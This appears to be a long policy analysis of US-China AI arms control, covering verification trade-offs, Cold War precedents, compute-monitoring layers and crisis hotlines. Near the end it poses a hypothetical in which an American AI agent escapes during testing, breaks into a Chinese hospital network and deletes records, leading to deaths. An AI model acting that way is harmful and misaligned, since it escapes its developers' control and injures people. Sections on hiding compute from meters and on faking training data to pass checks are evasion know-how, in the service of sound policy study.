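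Other scholars blame domestic politics or leaders' belief in nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections they want would expose too much, and that even a government bent on superiority should want to achieve it cheaply. The second reply is weaker for AI, because the leading country may hope a race will bring it a permanent advantage that no rival would concede in a negotiation.

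### How many inspections a deal can bear

Suppose that a deal is worth 10 units to a state. It must give its rival a 90% chance of catching any cheating, and every inspection exposes secrets worth 2 units. If one inspection catches cheating with probability q, then n inspections catch it with probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 0.3, six inspections have only an 88% chance of catching cheating, so the rival needs seven. Seven inspections expose 14 units of secrets, which is more than the deal is worth, so the state refuses. When q is 0.5, four inspections have a 94% chance of catching cheating and expose 8 units of secrets. The state gains 2 units overall and accepts the deal.

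Less revealing inspections could also make the first deal worthwhile. If each of the seven exposed secrets were worth 1.4 units, the total would be 9.8, just under the deal's value. American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The United States later asked for access to only one production plant, and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. American officials knew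 that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would catch enough.

The 90% requirement depends on the penalty for being caught cheating. Suppose a state gains 9 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold falls to 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Even the weaker inspectors can reach that in four visits, which expose 8 units of secrets. With a penalty of only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 95%. The better inspectors then need five visits, which expose 10 units of secrets and cancel out the whole value of the deal.

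An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that American governments are slow to punish violations because they are anxious to protect the negotiating process. According to the paper, they avoid calling out violations and keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If so, a rival has reason to discount American threats, and an AI agreement with the United States would need more intrusive inspection than the same agreement with a country that punishes violations more readily.

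The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the violation. If there is a 15% chance that the cheating happens somewhere closed to inspectors, the probability of detection cannot rise above 85%, however many visits they make elsewhere.

### When civil and military uses look alike

Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like a cargo ship, so the powers relied on spies and newspapers instead of inspectors to verify the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain feared they would see how badly supplied its forces were.

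In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe turn this contrast into a theory with two scales. Distinguishability measures how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civil one, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. Integration measures how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector will learn. Nuclear technology scores low on both. Inspectors have to go inside a fuel plant to see what it is making, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or warships. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections.

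A technology falls into what they call the "dead zone" if it is widely integrated and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. An agreement on such a technology would need more inspection than either side could accept. They classified 24 technologies and put five in this zone for some or all of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biological technology and space technology. Only biological weapons came under an agreement while in the zone, and that agreement had no verification system.

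The military and civilian uses of a technology can become harder or easier to tell apart over time. In the 1960s American officials were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Military and civilian rockets, meanwhile, became easier to tell apart. Once armies kept their long-range missiles in underground silos and space agencies built larger rockets of their own, the superpowers could limit missiles without visiting each other's launch sites.

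Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and in 2026 it mostly did. It scores low on distinguishability because the same model can find a flaw in a hospital's network for the hospital or for an attacker, and switching between the two uses may take only new instructions. It scores high on integration because a leading laboratory's models serve programmers, banks, scientists and, increasingly, armed forces. An inspector with free access to such a laboratory could see its training methods and its customers' data as well as whatever the agreement limits.

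The evidence for this prediction is weaker than it looks, however. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI itself as an enabling technology. They also score modern biological and chemical technology identically, as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and widely used in industry, but put only biology in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive ones, although the chemical industry pressed for limits that would protect its trade secrets. Verification is therefore difficult for a technology with a poor score, but still possible.

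Whether AI falls in the dead zone also depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military vehicles from civil ones by banning all motor vehicles, at an absurd cost to their economies. A cap on the size of every AI training run would likewise remove the need to tell military runs from civil ones, because inspectors would need to measure only computing power. The cap would take AI out of the dead zone for that purpose, but both countries would give up valuable civilian models. The oral understanding from Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions stays firmly in the dead zone, because inspectors would have to watch commanders at work to check it.

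Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments faced with such technologies should regulate behaviour, whose effects others can see, rather than capabilities. But a state then learns of a violation only after the damage is done, so this approach, like resilience, suits only harms from which a country can recover.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and banned a whole class of weapons. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American and British officials accepted this arrangement partly because they thought biological weapons added too little to a nuclear arsenal to make cheating worthwhile.

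Soviet leaders disagreed, and expanded their programme after signing. Biopreparat, an agency that officially made vaccines and medicines, ran much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found the story plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then raised the matter with Moscow in private. That is broadly consistent with NIPP's argument, although they had a good reason to avoid publicity, because they did not want to weaken the reforming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

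Inspections might not have settled the matter any sooner. In January 1991 American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for peaceful research, including a chamber for testing explosions. Their hosts offered an innocent explanation for everything, and the visitors left strongly suspicious but without proof. A later arrangement for mutual visits broke down over access to Russian military laboratories.

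The case is good evidence that a civilian industry can hide a weapons programme of tens of thousands of people for years. It is weaker evidence for the trade-off between transparency and security, because the negotiators of the early 1970s left out inspection partly out of indifference. Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as only moderate support for their theory. AI has the advantage that the data centres that train the most capable models are harder to disguise than a vaccine plant, which can make a militarily useful amount of anthrax.

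### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it because officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. Distant instruments record shaking, and its strength depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The Americans preferred to bury a cable close to the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the blast.

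For this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams compared the cable readings with seismic ones. Equipment so close to a weapon might also pick up signals that reveal the weapon's design, so the 1990 verification rules let the host guard against this. The treaty came into force that December.

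In terms of the worked example, the cable raised the chance of catching a violation, while the safeguards limited the secrets revealed. It helped that the visitors needed only one number. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with making later arms control easier, which is plausible, though relations between the two countries were already improving quickly. Many seismologists also believed distant instruments were already good enough, and independent American and Soviet scientists had begun their own seismic monitoring near the test sites in 1986. The experiment may therefore have resolved a political dispute more than a technical one.

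Neither side was trying to cheat in the 1988 experiment, so it tested the instruments and the hosts' willingness to admit visitors, but not whether the method would catch a determined violator. In an AI version with the same limited purpose, each of the two governments could run an agreed program in one of its own data centres and let the other's engineers try to measure how much computing power it used.

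### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding something. After the 2003 invasion, investigators established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz's study of captured recordings, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was secretly supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his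 personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

Of the three cases, Iraq shows the trade-off most clearly, because it resisted inspection when it had no weapons to hide. American suspicion was still reasonable, because Iraq had concealed most of its germ weapons programme for years after the 1991 war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspection had not endangered Saddam. That assumes Washington wanted to remove him mainly because of his weapons, and would have left him in power once it was sure they were gone.

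Iraq's experience also weakens the case for one remedy that Coe and Vaynman propose, an independent body that inspects a state and reports only whether it is complying. The UN inspectors were supposed to be independent. A similar body for AI would need experts who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for American or Chinese companies. Each government would wonder whom the other's experts were really serving.

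### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed behaviour

Iraq had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but before 1991 it worked on them in secret while international inspectors visited its declared sites. A few such cases do not show that the treaty failed, since it may have restrained many other countries. The good behaviour of most members does not show that it worked, either. If 80 countries with no interest in a bomb join a treaty and 20 with some interest stay out, the members will look far more restrained than the outsiders even if the treaty has no effect.

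Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' treaty records to estimate how inclined each government was to make such commitments, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty can change behaviour, though leaders' secret intentions could still distort it, as in the studies of nuclear aid. Membership also brings inspections, access to civil nuclear aid and pressure from other members, and the study does not show how much of the restraint came from inspections.

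The Iraqi deception led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider access to sites that states had not declared. Undeclared sites would also be a problem for AI agreements, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one for use on AI. The comparison works better for chips than for models. An inspector can detect the theft of plutonium by measuring how much is left, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

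### Six layers of checks on large AI projects

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the fullest plan for checking an AI agreement, also starts from the agency's approach. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared projects are what it says they are, and that their models pass any tests the agreement requires. They would also have to check that the state is not running undeclared projects in either known or hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will choose the least guarded route, so strong checks on declared projects are of little use if nobody is looking for hidden data centres.

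Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all these tasks. The table gives their view of how each layer works and how ready it is. The exposure column is based on what inspectors would have to see.

| Layer | What it checks | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | Almost everything the chip does, unless the analysis stays confidential | Simple versions are common, but secure ones pose unsolved problems and some chips may need replacing |
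| Taps on the links between chips | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Parts of models and training data | Some versions could fit existing chips, while the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing power | Little from the meters, more from re-running the work to check it | Needs research, new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
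| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff report, within agreed limits | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps and contradictions in their accounts | Trade secrets, if the questions stray | Could start soon, but accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Whatever spies can find | Already exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

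A power meter exposes few secrets, but its errors matter more as data centres grow. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or one million chip-days, and the meter is accurate to within 5%. The centre's owner could hide up to 50,000 chip-days. A secret project that needs 2,000 chips for 60 days would use 120,000, so inspectors would notice it. In a centre with 100,000 chips over the same period, a 5% error could hide 500,000 chip-days, enough for four such projects. Baker and colleagues say an agreement could be limited to much larger projects, perhaps those using hundreds of thousands of chips. The meters would then be accurate enough, but the agreement would not cover smaller projects.

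A meter cannot show what the chips were doing, but inspectors could check by re-running random pieces of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. If 5% of the pieces were false, a sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of including at least one. Each check is weak, but it exposes very little if the computer reports only "match" or "no match". A deal worth 10 units would still be worthwhile after 45 checks if each exposed less than about 0.22 units of secrets. The main technical worry is that a developer could design false data to pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

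Several imperfect layers of verification can add up to a strong system. Three layers that each have a 60% chance of catching a violation have a 94% chance together, provided that they fail independently. A government could try to make them fail together, for example by frightening employees into silence, which would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The technical layers are less exposed to such pressure but further from being ready to use. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they still expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review.

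Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start with possible agreements and ask how states could verify each one. The report covers five families of agreements, according to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The team's ideal is a scheme that proves compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets, which is the condition under which Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal. According to IAPS's summary, the report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to avoid relying on luck. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

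How close a tool can come to that ideal depends on what it is used to verify. In a brief described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says AI verification includes checking how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether they tested it properly. Inspectors could partly check how a system was trained with meters and sealed computers. Checking what it can do is harder, because that depends on elicitation methods that are risky to share with a rival.

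Supporters of slower AI development want governments to pay for the missing verification technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that it would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. This is a reasonable case for funding research, since a government that waits for an agreement before developing the technology will have nothing tested to offer at the negotiations. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and contests in which hired attackers try to defeat each method.

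The six layers would not verify every rule governments might want. A stolen model running on a few dozen chips could be dangerous but would fall below the threshold. Many military systems need too little computing power to be detected, and counting chips cannot show whether an officer reads an AI's recommendation before approving it. The layers are much better suited to verifying a limit on the largest models, which American leaders have so far opposed, than to verifying the understanding Bessent announced in Shenzhen.

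Verification methods may find an earlier use in trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how foreign customers use their chips, governments could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 instead restricted access according to who the customer is. A trial in which Chinese companies rented chips under agreed monitoring would give both governments practice in verification, at much less risk to each than opening its own leading laboratories.

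## Crisis channels and arms control talks

The US-China agreement of September 2026 does not provide for inspectors. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the new dialogue and incident channel restrain neither country's AI and have no means of enforcement, so she would judge them as confidence-building measures. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks it is too early for arms control because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

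That leaves the two governments relying on what they tell each other. A rival's statements are most useful when a government can check them against its own observations, as the best Cold War arrangements allowed. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) was an early argument for applying such precedents to AI.

### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The line connected teleprinters, not the red telephones usually shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, since a hurried conversation through interpreters would have been easier to misunderstand. Operators tested the line around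 the clock, often with passages from literature.

Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning, and they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. An American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the scene, which might have looked like an attack on Egypt, a Soviet ally. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could watch what the planes did next.

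Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, another Soviet ally, Kosygin used the line to warn that Moscow might take military action unless the Israelis stopped. Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria and pressed Israel to accept a ceasefire, which took hold that day.

It is hard to say how much the line contributed to this outcome. Both governments could also communicate through their embassies, and neither wanted a war. The message about the planes is the best evidence that the line helped, because a misunderstanding could have become dangerous within minutes and going through an ambassador would have been too slow.

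### Rules for ships and notices of missile launches

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other by steering too close or aiming their guns. In May 1967, an American destroyer scraped hulls with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. The two navies also met every year to review the incidents each had recorded.

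The agreement needed no inspectors because both crews in an incident saw what happened and could photograph it. The officers at the annual meetings were sailors who shared an interest in avoiding collisions, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. But the rules could not settle political disputes about where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

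The US-China maritime talks, which Godek and Elmgren take as a model for AI, resemble those annual meetings. Officers at a November 2025 session in Hawaii reviewed typical encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft, 24 Chasa reports. China's navy also used its public statement about the session to criticise American patrols near its coast.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine business. Their staff work day and night and send short messages in fixed formats, for example to announce a missile test. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, it said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. A false launch notice would be of little use, because the other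 side's satellites and radars can detect launches.

The centres worked less well when Washington complained about something Moscow could deny. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, denying the accusation.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, Al-Sayed (2026) identifies another limit of the centres as a model for AI. Governments own their missiles, so they know when they are about to launch one. But private companies build the most advanced AI, and the public learned of some recent break-ins only because the companies chose to report them.

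### Calls that China did not answer

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. The two countries had opened a hotline between their presidents three years earlier, but for hours senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

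In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defense ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University. She explains that nobody in the Chinese chain of command wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Junior officers have no authority to act on their own.

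Chinese officials have also had a reason to keep such lines weak. Some have compared them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, because American forces might take more risks near China's coast if they knew they could explain themselves afterwards. In both cases, silence gave Beijing time to decide what to demand. In 1967, by contrast, Kosygin had reason to communicate quickly, because each hour of delay brought his allies closer to defeat.

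China sometimes suspends talks deliberately. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including the regular maritime meeting on avoiding accidents. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation against illegal drugs. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023. The Chinese and American militaries thus went more than a year without the maritime meeting, at a time when an accident was more likely than usual.

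These episodes are a serious warning for the AI channel, though they do not show that it will fail. Officials may find it easier to answer a call about a runaway computer program than one about a spy plane, because they would not have to take a position on anyone's territory. Having staff at both ends already in regular contact would also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals.

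### Bargaining and legitimacy

When a government wants to discuss AI safety, its rival may want to discuss something else. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that after the Geneva talks of May 2024, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure". If the Americans had wanted a safety agreement badly enough, they might have loosened export controls to get one.

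Washington can refuse to make that trade. It kept chip controls out of its September 2026 proposal for the incident channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and Beijing still agreed to set up the channel within days. Brookings recommends leaving out open-source policy and Chinese access to American models as well, and sending technical experts along with senior officials. Engineers who meet to compare ways of containing an AI agent have less reason to argue about chips, though their governments can still cancel the meeting over a chip dispute.

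Talks can also raise a rival's standing. In June 2018 Trump became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader. Kim Jong Un gained prestige at home and abroad, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. In return Kim made a vague promise to work towards denuclearisation, and he kept his nuclear weapons.

China has much less to gain in this way because every major government already deals with it, and Bessent openly calls it the world's second AI power. It might gain some standing to question how Washington supervises American companies, but Washington would gain the same standing over Chinese ones. According to a commentary posted online by CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, the United States has the advantage because Beijing has published no clear agenda for the dialogue and so lets Washington shape how the world understands the talks.

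### False reassurance and deception

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a missile launched from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

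The Norwegians had good reason to think they had prevented a misunderstanding. A sender is falsely reassured whenever a warning is delivered but not passed on to the people who need it. If five people in turn must pass on a message, and each does so promptly 90% of the time, it arrives on time only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Hourly tests like those on the Moscow line show only that the machines work. Governments can find gaps in the rest of the chain by sending realistic test warnings and timing how long they take to reach the people who need them.

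A rival may also use the channel to lie. From 1961 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met regularly with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who passed private messages between the president and Khrushchev. In early October 1962 Bolshakov brought Khrushchev's assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive, although Soviet crews were already installing nuclear missiles there. Bolshakov may not have known about the missiles.

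American spy planes photographed the missile sites on 14 October, so the lie did not hide them for long. Khrushchev had told the same lie through other diplomats and in public, and it might have fooled Washington even without a private channel. The lie also lost Khrushchev a useful messenger, because the Kennedys no longer trusted Bolshakov. A private channel makes deception more dangerous mainly when the government receiving the messages stops looking for other evidence.

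### The veto in the talks on autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating over weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

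The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria and five others had formally proposed treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members agreed instead to have an expert group spend two years developing an "instrument" and advise them on whether to make it binding.

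This is a small step forward. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the same group had reached consensus before the conference on what elements the rules might contain, but left open whether they would be legally binding. After more than ten years of discussion, governments now have a mandate to turn those elements into a text, but they still have not decided to write a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

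The consensus rule also let one country use up time. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections about procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week. Procedural disputes also stopped members from reviewing how well governments were following the existing convention, while civilian casualties were rising.

Such a rule blocks more proposals in large groups. If each of 128 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Two governments with the same chance of objecting would agree 98% of the time. Real objections are less random, and in Geneva the most important ones came from a few countries with large arms industries.

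Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the convention. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, and in October, 163 states supported a committee resolution there calling for negotiations. Campaigners took a similar route in the 1990s, when the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada led separate negotiations, and most countries joined the resulting treaty of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never did, and several European countries near Russia have recently left it. A majority can write strong rules this way, but an autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use such weapons.

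The outcome in Geneva also casts some doubt on the Shenzhen understanding about military AI. Hours after Bessent announced the understanding, the United States was still resisting binding rules on the same subject. A government can accept a principle without wanting it in a treaty, but the two positions suggest that the United States intends to decide for itself what human involvement means.

### The expert proposals of September 2026

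Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had suggested more precise rules in proposals published together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, which has met 14 times since 2019, according to CISS.

Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to AsiaOne, she worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes banning AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a military hotline for AI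 incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

These rules would be almost impossible to verify from outside, but they could still affect what happens after an attack. If Washington had promised that only humans would start such attacks, it could no longer blame one on a military AI system acting alone without admitting that it had broken its promise. Such a promise would give each government a reason to control its own systems more tightly, but also a reason to hide accidents. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the proposals.

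A private company's agent can cause harm that no government ordered or even knew about. Jiang's hotline could carry a warning about such an agent, but the rules on military attacks would not cover its maker.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing a new AI agent on a Saturday evening in California. The agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, where it is already Sunday morning. It deletes patient records and shuts down the computers doctors use to monitor intensive care patients. Two patients die while staff are moving them to another hospital. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

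The US government can warn China about an AI incident only if it knows one has happened, and no federal law requires the company involved to report it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin make this point in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to identify and fix safety problems, but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator, is working on a way to report incidents.

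State laws fill part of the gap. California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including some in which they lose control of a model, and New York's law sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could therefore obey the law without informing the White House during the most dangerous hours.

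China's reporting deadline is much shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical networks there have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident. Beijing would therefore probably hear from the hospital before Washington heard from the company, and the first message on the channel might be a question from China. Under a 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, either side could ask the other for information about an unexplained incident as well as send a warning.

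China would have its own difficulties if the agent were Chinese. Lee and Hedlin explain that several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that have no power to demand a company's records.

Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would likely trigger a warning. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Bessent has also described the channel as one for "serious" incidents, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

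Suppose that American agents break into 200 Chinese systems in a year and cause serious harm in two of them. Under Triolo's trigger, Beijing would receive 200 warnings, all but two about minor incidents, and its staff might stop treating them as urgent. Under Chan's, it would receive only two warnings, but the one about the hospital in Chengdu would arrive after the screens there had gone dark.

Two levels of notice would avoid much of this problem. The governments could exchange a weekly list of minor intrusions. They could send an urgent warning as soon as an agent entered a hospital or power grid, or its maker could not stop it. The weekly list would also keep staff in practice, as missile notices do at the nuclear centres.

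An officer who needs permission from the top leadership to answer a crisis channel cannot respond quickly enough to a hospital emergency on a Sunday morning. Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff answer instead, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Both governments could authorise these staff in advance to confirm receipt of a warning and exchange technical facts, without accepting blame or commenting on intentions. Their political superiors could then take longer over an official response. This would deal with the delay Freeman describes, but not with a deliberate order from Beijing to stay silent.

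Jiang's military hotline would be a poor first choice for this case, because a call from the Pentagon might make an accident look more like an attack. Sisson told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff would need clear instructions about when to alert the leaders, and would need to know whom to call. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI, but in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility.

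**What to disclose.** Chan recommends "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents and expand with experience. In the Chengdu case, the most urgent information is also among the least sensitive:

| What Washington could send | How it would help | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped and which internet addresses it used | Technicians could block it and look for other victims | Very little |
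| How to stop the agent | The hospital could recover sooner | Little, if the method works only on that agent |
| The security flaw it used | Other hospitals could repair the same flaw | A way into American hospitals that have not repaired it |
| A full record of what it did | Investigators could look for signs of a human order | Hacking methods that others could copy |
| A copy of the model | Investigators could test whether it attacks hospitals by itself | Almost everything the company wants to protect |

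Washington could send the first two immediately. It could wait a day or two to disclose the flaw while American hospitals repaired their systems, but Chinese hospitals would remain exposed during the delay. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. If Beijing published the American warning to embarrass Washington, Washington might include much less in the next one.

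In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An apology alone would not let Beijing tell an accident from an attack, because the US government could send the same one in either case.

Suppose Beijing starts with a 30% suspicion that Washington ordered the attack. It expects Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one after 40% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once a warning arrives is:

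0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 18%

Even a message that Beijing cannot verify reduces its suspicion if an innocent government is more likely than a guilty one to send it. Silence would raise that suspicion from 30% to 56%. If Beijing thought Washington equally likely to send the message whether it was innocent or guilty, its suspicion would stay at 30%.

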